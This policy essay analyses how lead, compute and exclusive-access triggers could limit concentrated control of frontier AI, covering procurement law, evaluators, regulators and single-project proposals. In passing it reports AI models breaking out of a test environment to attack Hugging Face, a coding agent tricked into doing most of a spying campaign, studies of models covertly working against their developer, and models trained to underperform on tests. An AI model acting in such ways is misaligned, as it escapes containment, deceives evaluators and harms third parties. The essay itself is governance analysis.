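The Department depended on Anthropic to some extent, but not for long. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The Department initially allowed about six months for a replacement, and about eight months after the designation its spokesperson confirmed that use had ended. The litigation may explain part of the delay. A trigger set at six months would have been only narrowly met or missed.

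Privileged access was the clearest of the three. Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the public version. Its monitoring system could record risky prompts but not block them, and Anthropic could not see the records, so no one outside the government could monitor how the model was used. If Anthropic had accepted the Department's terms, it would also have removed the last two restrictions. However, other government bodies could obtain Claude Gov too, so the Department did not have exclusive access, and nothing in the court's findings suggests that the model was more capable than Anthropic's others.

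A mutual-dependence trigger would not have applied to this relationship, because both sides could end it and eventually did. Before then, the government came close to cutting a leading developer off from every company that works for the military. A government can coerce a developer without being its main customer, so a trigger based only on dependence would not cover this kind of power.

### Holding back releases

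A government could also gain privileged access by delaying a model's release to everyone else. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI gives no example with the claim, so "regularly" needs better evidence. The best-known case is the brief suspension of Mythos and Fable in June, which gave officials a say in who could use one of the strongest models, at least for a time.

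Officials have also had early information about models and early access to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before any outsider could use it, and Google offered the government early access to Argon. But early access is not necessarily exclusive. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos at about the same time as the companies in Project Glasswing. Other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on its most powerful model even while the Department called the company a supply chain risk.

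Whether delaying a model's release concentrates power depends on what officials do with the model in the meantime. Suppose a developer gives a government institute a new model in March, and the government blocks its release until June. If only the institute's testers can use it, the government gains little besides information. If the testers pass it to an intelligence agency, then for three months the agency has cyber capabilities that nobody outside the developer can match. Unless the government publishes its criteria for blocking a release, outsiders can't tell whether officials are holding the model back because it is dangerous or to keep its capabilities for themselves.

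ARI would give officials emergency power to halt a model's development, internal use or release, but only senior officials in named offices could issue an order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would make it much harder to delay a release for an unstated reason. A rule aimed at concentrated power could also bar agencies from using a model for operations while the government is keeping it from everyone else.

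### What procurement law asks of a single supplier

American law already requires officials to justify buying from one supplier. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, federal agencies must normally hold an open competition. The law allows seven exceptions, including cases where only one responsible supplier can meet the need and cases of unusual and compelling urgency.

An official who wants to use an exception must usually justify it in writing before awarding the contract. The official must explain why the exception applies, describe the search for alternatives, list any other companies that expressed interest, and set out how the agency will remove barriers to competition before it buys again. The contracting officer can approve the justification for a small contract. Larger contracts need approval from an official responsible for promoting competition, then from the head of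 the buying organisation, and for the largest contracts from the agency's most senior procurement executive. The agency must normally publish the justification after the award, with sensitive details removed.

One exception lets an agency limit the number of bidders if revealing what it needs would compromise national security. The agency must still invite offers from as many suppliers as practicable. Under long-standing regulations, classification alone is not a sufficient reason to limit bidding. A separate public-interest exception requires the head of the agency to make the decision personally and notify Congress 30 days before the award.

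These rules are a useful model for a dependence trigger because they require officials to explain the choice of a single supplier but don't ban it. The requirement to plan for more competition is especially relevant because the danger grows the longer an agency relies on one model. But the review takes place when an agency awards a contract, so a supplier that wins five fair competitions in a row can become impossible to replace without any official having to justify the dependence. Most of these rules also don't apply to the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, which it often uses for prototypes.

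Counting contracts can also hide dependence on one model. The Department received Claude through other companies' platforms. Suppose it buys five systems from five contractors after five competitions, and four of the contractors build on the same model. Procurement records would show five suppliers, although four of the five systems would fail or turn disloyal together. A dependence trigger would therefore have to count the underlying models. Earlier in 2026, the Department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, so it could also ask them which models they do use.

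A similar review could apply when an agency excludes a supplier. The law that Judge Lin considered already requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to notify Congress. A dependence rule could also require a statement of how many comparable suppliers would remain, because excluding one of two suppliers increases dependence much more than excluding one of four.

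Such a review would work only if officials had to take it seriously. The appeals court excused the Department's procedural failures in Anthropic's case, and courts often defer to the government on national security. The approving official also works for the government whose dependence is under review. A stronger version would send each justification to Congress, including the classified parts, and require the agency to test a second supplier before renewing the contract.

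## Who would observe and enforce the triggers

Control-based triggers are hard to enforce because the people who can see how far ahead a developer is, or who has access to its best model, usually have a stake in whether a trigger is met. Companies and governments set up a lot of new oversight in the autumn of 2026, but nearly all of it addresses accidents and misuse.

### The developer's board and staff

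A developer's directors and senior staff are in the best position to notice exclusive access. They can find out who uses the best internal model, which filters apply and how much each government pays the company. They know much less about rivals' unreleased models, so they can't measure the company's lead on their own. A board can demand internal documents and can usually dismiss the chief executive. But directors look after the interests of a company that profits from being ahead, so they have little reason to report that its lead is too large.

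The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives boards a new role. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this one-page agreement on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of oversight that the companies promised:

- controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent models from hacking into other systems
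- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the other layers and receives their reports

None of these layers covers who may use the strongest model or how far ahead its developer is. The Accord is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

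Employees may notice things that directors don't hear about. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A researcher who discovered that the chief executive had an unmonitored model would have a weaker claim to protection, because exclusive access alone is not a catastrophic danger under that law. The law also doesn't protect staff who take their concerns to an outside evaluator.

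CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever caused the dismissals, a law that relies on staff to report exclusive access should explicitly allow them to talk to outside evaluators.

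### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo was seeking this kind of work, but its argument applies strongly to an exclusive-access trigger, because the period of exclusive access is nearly over by the time of a test just before release.

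Anthropic has given evaluators the most freedom so far. On 15 October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving METR "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's plan. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

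The terms differ a great deal. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, as described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
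| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but can ask METR to remove narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another of Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

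Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine is not a neutral critic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement contains that condition. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

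These conditions may be tolerable in a study of how a model behaves, but they would be much more damaging to an investigation of senior executives. An employee is unlikely to accuse the chief executive of evading monitoring if the company has to join the conversation.

The assessments are also poorly targeted at power concentration. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's work is the most relevant, because a model with a secret loyalty might covertly work against its developer. But if the chief executive had ordered the loyalty, the assessors would first have to decide whose intentions counted as the developer's.

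METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle compare their unreleased models. Such a comparison would be the best available evidence of a lead, but METR would need both companies' permission and a much broader assignment at OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, and suggests using a third party as an intermediary. The same arrangement would suit model comparisons.

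Evaluators can publish criticism, but they can't compel a developer to do anything. They also have few resources. According to Mother Jones, the outside team that investigated July's attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team considered less reliable than human researchers.

Evaluators have another conflict of interest when the developer they evaluate pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluations, although the two also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Every frontier developer could instead pay a fee that funds evaluators chosen by a public body.

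### Cloud and chip companies

Cloud companies can see how many chips a developer rents, and chip companies know who buys their chips, so they are the outsiders best placed to observe a compute-share trigger. They might also notice a developer moving chips from serving customers to internal work, though encryption and privacy terms limit what they can learn about that work. They can't tell from the number of chips how good the resulting model is.

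A cloud company's contract sometimes lets it suspend a customer, but no general American law requires the company to tell a regulator that one developer's share has become too large. The export rules on chip access deal with restricted foreign companies. A trigger law would need to require cloud companies to report a developer's share and let a regulator compare their reports with the developer's own.

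Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the largest cloud companies, would be poor enforcers because they invest in frontier developers, sell them computing power and compete with them. Each has a reason to report some customers more eagerly than others. A law should therefore let them supply records but leave somebody else to decide whether a trigger has been met.

### Competition authorities and the FTC inquiry

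Competition authorities could observe market shares, exclusive contracts and some kinds of dependence. They can demand documents, block mergers and, in some cases, ask a court to break up a company. But these powers mostly depend on a merger or on harmful conduct, as the rules on dominance show.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. By 15 October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. It requested documents about safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and information about privacy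 policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Unlike an embedded evaluator, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands. But its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is about risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A separate FTC inquiry in 2024 was more relevant to concentration of control because it examined how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, could affect competition.

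The FTC conducted the 2024 inquiry under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file annual or special reports even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The agency could therefore probably ask developers about their computing power, exclusive contracts and internal models without a new statute. It would still need a separate legal basis to impose duties on a company merely for being far ahead.

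The FTC's investigation also covers the evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). There may be a good reason, since METR has evidence about the incidents. But an evaluator that depends on developers for access and is under investigation by the government could be vulnerable to pressure from both.

### AI regulators in Europe and American states

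The European Commission has the strongest direct powers over frontier models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model, including through its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

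These powers could reveal evidence of exclusive access, but they were not written to limit it. The EU's code of practice requires developers of the most capable models to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Concentrated power is not one of the four. The Act generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and it excludes AI systems used solely for military or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore have trouble overseeing the two kinds of secret use that matter most for concentrated power.

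California can learn more about internal use. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This schedule is a useful precedent for a reporting date. But the summary covers catastrophic risk, so a company with a two-year lead might have nothing alarming to report. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that earns billions.

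New York's RAISE Act, most of which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Officials can use the register to identify which companies to question, but not to learn how far ahead each company is. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors. An auditor validated under these laws could also check facts about who controls frontier AI, but another law would have to require that.

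*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry of frontier models. For each model, developers would disclose the training compute, data, test results, and what they knew about its capabilities and risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so the government could quickly stop businesses from using a model by suspending its registration. The registry would also let officials compare all the developers that sell in the country.

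This registry would be one of the best ways to detect a growing lead among models for sale. It would work less well for a model that a developer kept to itself, because no buyers would check its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether the checks should cover purely internal use.

Ball prefers private regulators. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection would be a poor incentive for a company that kept its best model for internal work, since no customer could misuse it.

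### Legislatures, courts and foreign governments

A legislature can summon executives and officials to testify, and can change the law if it finds a gap. It could be best placed to observe dependence between a developer and a government, because it controls public spending and can ask both sides for records. Crowell & Moring reports that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation. These are mainly safety measures. But legislators may protect a president who belongs to their party, or a large employer in their district.

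Courts can order both companies and governments to produce evidence, as the Anthropic case showed, but they act only when somebody sues. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged breaches of consumer protection law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. States can therefore act without the federal government. But a plaintiff must still show that the defendant broke an existing law, and it is not illegal to hold the world's best model.

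A foreign government can test models sold in its market and bar companies that won't cooperate. A developer may also let a foreign institute test an unreleased model, as has happened with Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute has no general legal right to demand this. Foreign governments also have their own companies to protect and want the strongest capabilities for themselves. The home government may reasonably fear that an inspection would be used for espionage.

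### When the government enforces a rule against its own advantage

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced in October, shows how easily the roles of regulator and customer can overlap. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairmen include Andrew Ferguson, who leads the FTC, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who demanded access to Claude for all lawful uses, is a member. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

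Ferguson therefore investigates AI developers while working alongside officials who want to use the developers' models for war and intelligence. This doesn't prove that anyone has abused the arrangement. The task force's stated subjects include civil liberties, and a government can hardly manage the risks of AI without consulting its security agencies. But if only those agencies knew about an exceptionally capable model, nobody else would know to object when they asked for exclusive use of it.

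UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, reports that the task force called incident reporting a national security duty, with no penalties and no stated means of checking compliance. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, published afterwards, reports that the group is still considering mandatory reporting. The recipient of these reports matters because, if a future law extended them to unreleased capabilities, intelligence officials could be among the first outsiders to learn what a leader could do.

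Hadfield's registry has a similar weakness, since developers would disclose information only to the government. She has good reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets, and she allows for public disclosure under other laws. But to guard against power concentration, the disclosures should go to more than one recipient.

Suppose four officials receive a warning and each would ignore it half the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all four ignore it is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). If all four follow the same president's orders, the chance is 50 per cent. Sending the warning to more agencies under one president would achieve little. Congressional committees (including the minority party), a state attorney general and an allied country's AI institute would be better recipients.

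Every extra recipient also increases the risk of a leak. To limit that risk, the notice could describe how far ahead the company is and who can use the model, without revealing how the model works. The allied institute could receive the evaluators' findings without a copy of the model. Legislators and judges with security clearance could review the classified parts.

These measures would make secret exclusive access harder to arrange and give opponents evidence while they could still act on it, but they would not stop a president who defied Congress and the courts.

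### A worked example

The illustrative trigger below combines a measure of lead with a rule about internal access. No law or company policy contains it, and its numbers are choices that a legislature would have to test.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who must report | Any company or government agency that has trained a frontier model under California's definition, whatever its revenue |
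| Measure | How many months rivals would need to match the developer's best model in use, released or not |
| Level | Fewer than two independent rivals are less than six months behind, and the model crosses an agreed capability threshold |
| Reporting date | The last day of each quarter, with results due within 30 days |
| Checker | Evaluators whom a public body chooses, working inside every covered developer |
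| Appeal | The developer has 14 days to appeal, and a court has 60 days to decide |
| Consequence | Disclosure after the first report that meets the condition, and external review after a second in a row |
| Release condition | Two independent rivals are less than five months behind on two reports in a row |

A rival that is level or ahead would also count as less than six months behind.

Suppose companies A, B and C are the only developers near the frontier. On 31 March, the evaluators run the same confidential tests on each company's best model. A is 10 points ahead of B and 12 ahead of C on an index like Epoch AI's. Rivals are improving by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, so B is 8 months behind and C is 9.6. A's model also crosses the capability threshold, so the condition is met and A must disclose who can use its best model.

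If the measured gap could be off by 2 points, B might be only 6.4 months behind, which is still above the six-month threshold. A law should require the whole range of possible lags to exceed the threshold, so that a small measurement error would not trigger new duties for a company.

On 30 June, the gaps are 11 and 13 points, or 8.8 and 10.4 months. The evaluators confirm this by 30 July, and external review begins. Company A appeals on 13 August, arguing that the tests favoured its strengths, and the court must decide by 12 October. The review continues during the appeal because the company could otherwise use the delay to extend its lead. The court could still suspend a demand that would cause irreversible harm, such as revealing a trade secret to a rival.

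If B later comes within four months of A but C is still eight months behind, A's duties continue. They end only after both rivals have been less than five months behind on two reports in a row. The release level is five months rather than six so that a company whose lead hovers around six months doesn't keep moving in and out of the rules.

Judging by public test scores, probably no company would meet this trigger now. The first round of confidential reports would help show whether any company's unreleased models give it a longer lead than those scores suggest, even if that round imposed no other duties.

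### From disclosure to separation

Consequences should get heavier only as the evidence gets stronger. Disclosure is the mildest and could follow the first report automatically. The developer would state how many people can use its best model without safeguards, whether anyone is exempt from monitoring, and which governments have access. The public could receive a short version. A false alarm would cause the company some embarrassment and paperwork.

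During an external review, the evaluators could use the unfiltered model, read the logs of senior executives and speak to staff in private. They could publish their conclusions without the company's consent, subject to narrow redactions. The review would be more intrusive, but the company could keep selling its products and improving its models.

Shared access would require the developer to let other vetted organisations use the same capabilities, for example to protect hospitals or check a government's plans. A reasonable trigger for this would be a lead of more than 12 months, or evidence from the review that somebody has unmonitored access. Because sharing could help criminals, the evaluators would first have to approve each recipient's security. The developer could keep the model on its own servers, but would need a court's permission to cut off a recipient that had criticised it.

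Structural separation would force a company to divide its businesses, for instance by selling its cloud division or separating its military work from its research. It should require a court order and strong evidence that milder measures had failed, perhaps because the company had obstructed the reviewers or abused its position. Separation is hard to reverse, could create more copies of a dangerous model, and could weaken a company whose foreign rivals face no such rule.

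### Testing the example

A company could hide its lead by giving the evaluators a weaker model or training its best model to do badly on the tests. The evaluators would need to compare the reported models with training records, staff interviews and cloud companies' accounts of chip use. If a developer the size of OpenAI, with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could explain its use of only 1.5 million, the evaluators could ask how the other 240,000 were used.

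Small projects would be harder to find. One per cent of that developer's chips, running at their rated speed, could cross California's training threshold in about five weeks. That much compute would probably not be enough to train the world's best model from scratch, but it might be enough to modify an existing one in secret. Compute records can't replace whistleblowers, and the penalty for lying has to be large enough to deter it. A fine based on turnover, like the EU's, would do that better than a fine of $1 million.

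The leader could also try to create fake rivals by licensing its model to two friendly start-ups. A start-up should count as independent only if it can keep using and improving its model without the leader's permission. A competitor that owns shares in the leader, as Google does in Anthropic, should count as independent unless either company can direct or disable the other's work.

Government agencies must report too, so moving a project into a government laboratory would not avoid this trigger. But officials could classify the results and refuse access to evaluators without security clearances. The law would need to provide cleared evaluators and have them report directly to Congress. Otherwise, the transfer would hide the kind of exclusive access the trigger was meant to reveal.

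Delay is a serious weakness of the example. If A pulls ahead on 1 January, disclosure may not begin until 30 April, and external review until 30 July. If A is improving twice as fast as its rivals, its lead grows by about a month every month, so it could gain another seven months before the review starts. The evaluators should therefore have the power to require an early report when they see a sudden jump, and to begin a review at once if the lead already exceeds a year. They would also need to be inside the company before the jump, because negotiating access afterwards could take months.

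## Whether spreading access is safer than concentrating it

A law that made the leading developer share its capabilities would reduce the danger that the few people with access to the strongest AI come to dominate everyone else. But it would also let more people use that AI, and some of them would be criminals or work for hostile states.

Those who favour several comparable developers think that rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and that competition gives customers better AI sooner and at lower prices. Others favour fewer developers because they think a small number of them could protect their models better, race each other less and keep help with weapons from people who would use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the outcome depends partly on whether anyone can contest the decisions of the people in control, and does not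 take either side.

### Who should have a dangerous capability

Forethought's report on coups compares giving an AI capability to no one, one actor, several trusted actors, or everyone. It strongly advises against giving it to one actor. Giving it to no one is less safe than it looks, because anyone who got around the safeguards would be the only user. Public access does the most to prevent exclusive access, and Forethought thinks most capabilities are harmless enough to make public. For the exceptions, it recommends giving access to several trusted actors, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature.

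Forethought's advice differs by capability:

| Capability | Who should have it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Very few users | Several government bodies oversee development and use |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | Several parties check that users repair flaws and don't secretly exploit them |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and safety institutes | No small group gets better models or more computing power than the rest |
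| Strategy, including political planning and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Trusted actors get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives |

Toh and Jain would narrow access to any AI system as it becomes more capable, though they also warn against locking down systems that pose little risk. Forethought would agree about AI's weapons capabilities but not about its skill at strategy. An AI system that gives excellent political advice is dangerous mainly when only one group has it, so the case for sharing it gets stronger as the system improves.

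In practice, one model may have all four capabilities. A developer can then share the model's strategic skills and withhold its hacking skills only if the filters work. Forethought admits that defensive and offensive hacking are hard to separate, since a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it.

### The case for fewer developers

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the most extreme version of concentration, a merger of all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, could use the government's best protection, and would have no Western rival to race. Combining Western chips might also extend its lead over China, leaving more time to pause when the models became dangerous.

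Each of these advantages could be smaller than it looks. A merged project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. China might respond by merging its own projects. Politicians who had justified the merger as the way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. And a government could secure several companies, or restrain a race between them, without merging them.

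Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It lists several ways this could be wrong, including that it may only be possible to secure a single project. It also puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many in the field do. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to escape human control could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single project that can stop development.

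### Plans for a joint project

As an alternative to both competing companies and a national project, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would share the cost of the largest training runs. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get different levels of access. The United States would probably make the final decisions, but allies could object or withdraw, and several control parts of the chip supply chain.

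Belfield ranks an allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties:

| What the project should offer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Less racing, less risk of conflict and less misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

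Belfield's security ranking has some support. He reports that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none was likely to stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal insider. But the ranks are his own judgments and don't show how large the differences are. The table also leaves out the important alternative of several private developers under strong regulation who can check one another.

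Belfield would add oversight by Congress and the courts, protection for whistleblowers, and funding in stages so that the partners could stop after a pilot. Users would access the model on central servers, or licensed organisations in each country would hold monitored copies. He concedes that the plan could cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, especially if chipmakers eventually sold their newest chips only to the partnership. Such a project would by design meet nearly every control-based trigger, so a trigger law should cover it too.

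Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific about checks on the United States. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. Each founding country's leaders could shut down the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and six would have to agree to unlock them.

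The voting rule may be weaker than it looks. Outside investors could buy 23 per cent of the shares, but companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and those shares were left out of the count, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5 per cent (52 ÷ 77), just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six founders agree. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than one in use, because a model normally has to be unlocked to run.

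A footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* expresses growing doubt about this plan, which the author had tentatively favoured. The author now thinks it more likely that automated research will cause only a modest acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe enough. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* describes a milder option. It would restrict only very large training runs that help to automate AI research, and leave companies free to compete on everything else.

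Allies could also add a competitor. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites Airbus as a precedent. Several European countries created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners, and it now has most of the market. The frontier AI market would be harder to enter. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year.

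### What nuclear technology can show

The Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known precedent for a single AI project. According to Belfield, officials kept much of its money in an account hidden from the cabinet, the vice-president and Congress. They still failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was one of several people who spied for Moscow.

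The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a central project can escape democratic scrutiny and still lose its secrets, but not that several projects would have leaked less. Nobody used the bomb to seize power in Washington, perhaps because building and delivering it took thousands of people, whereas using advanced AI to do so might take very few. Theft would also do more damage with AI. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after Klaus Fuchs passed on what he knew, but a thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

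Civil nuclear power offers a model for a compromise between concentrating access to AI in one holder and spreading it to many. Belfield compares shared AI access to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends low-enriched fuel to power stations, while inspectors check that nobody diverts the uranium. A developer could likewise let others use its model without giving them the weights. But low-enriched fuel is much less dangerous than bomb material, whereas a shared model may be as capable as the original. Theft of the weights would also be harder to detect, because inspectors can weigh uranium to see if any is missing, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

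### What followed the restricted releases of 2026

Three and a half months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

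These results suggest that restricting the best models gave defenders some time. A criminal who relied on open models in July still lacked the most serious hacking abilities. But Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the exploit benchmark, up from 24 per cent for the previous best open model, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. The results can't show whether defenders used the time well. Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws is for flaws found, not flaws repaired, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

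In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations, and broke into a few of them. This is strong evidence that broad access lets outsiders misuse a model despite its safeguards. However, Anthropic could detect the campaign because it hosted the model. It could not have monitored spies running their own copy of the weights, so the incident is a better argument against giving out weights than against wide access to a hosted model.

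Narrow access also has risks. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The attack didn't require a public release, but it was a failure of containment and isn't evidence that executives would use such models to seize power.

The US Commerce Department's order in June had the clearest effect on who could use the strongest AI. It required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order shows that a government can withdraw access within days, but it's unclear from the order whether officials were worried about cyberattacks, as they apparently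 claimed, or wanted to control the models themselves.

### Punishing a careful leader

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and wants to spend four of them making its next model safe. If a trigger forces it to share its methods with rivals, a less careful company could release a similar model first, so the developer might skip the safety work. The same requirement could also intensify the race between the United States and China, because a smaller American lead would leave less time for caution.

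Inspections would reduce the developer's lead by much less. If they took two weeks, an eight-month lead would shrink to seven and a half months. Evaluators could keep the details of the developer's research confidential, though rivals might still speed up once they learned how far behind they were.

A law could also let the leading company postpone any duty to share capabilities while it delays a model for safety reasons that the evaluators accept. But the law should not let the company postpone inspections, because its executives could then use the model in secret while claiming to be cautious about releasing it.

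### Spreading a dangerous capability

Forced sharing could do more serious damage by making theft of a model's weights more likely. If each company that holds the weights has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing them to a thief in a given year, the risk of at least one theft that year is 5 per cent with one holder and nearly 23 per cent with five (1 − 0.95⁵). A single project might attract more attacks, which would narrow the gap, but the weights can't be recalled after even one theft.

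Open release is the most extreme case of this risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says open weights help new developers compete and give more people influence over AI, but it does not treat these benefits as enough reason to release any particular model.

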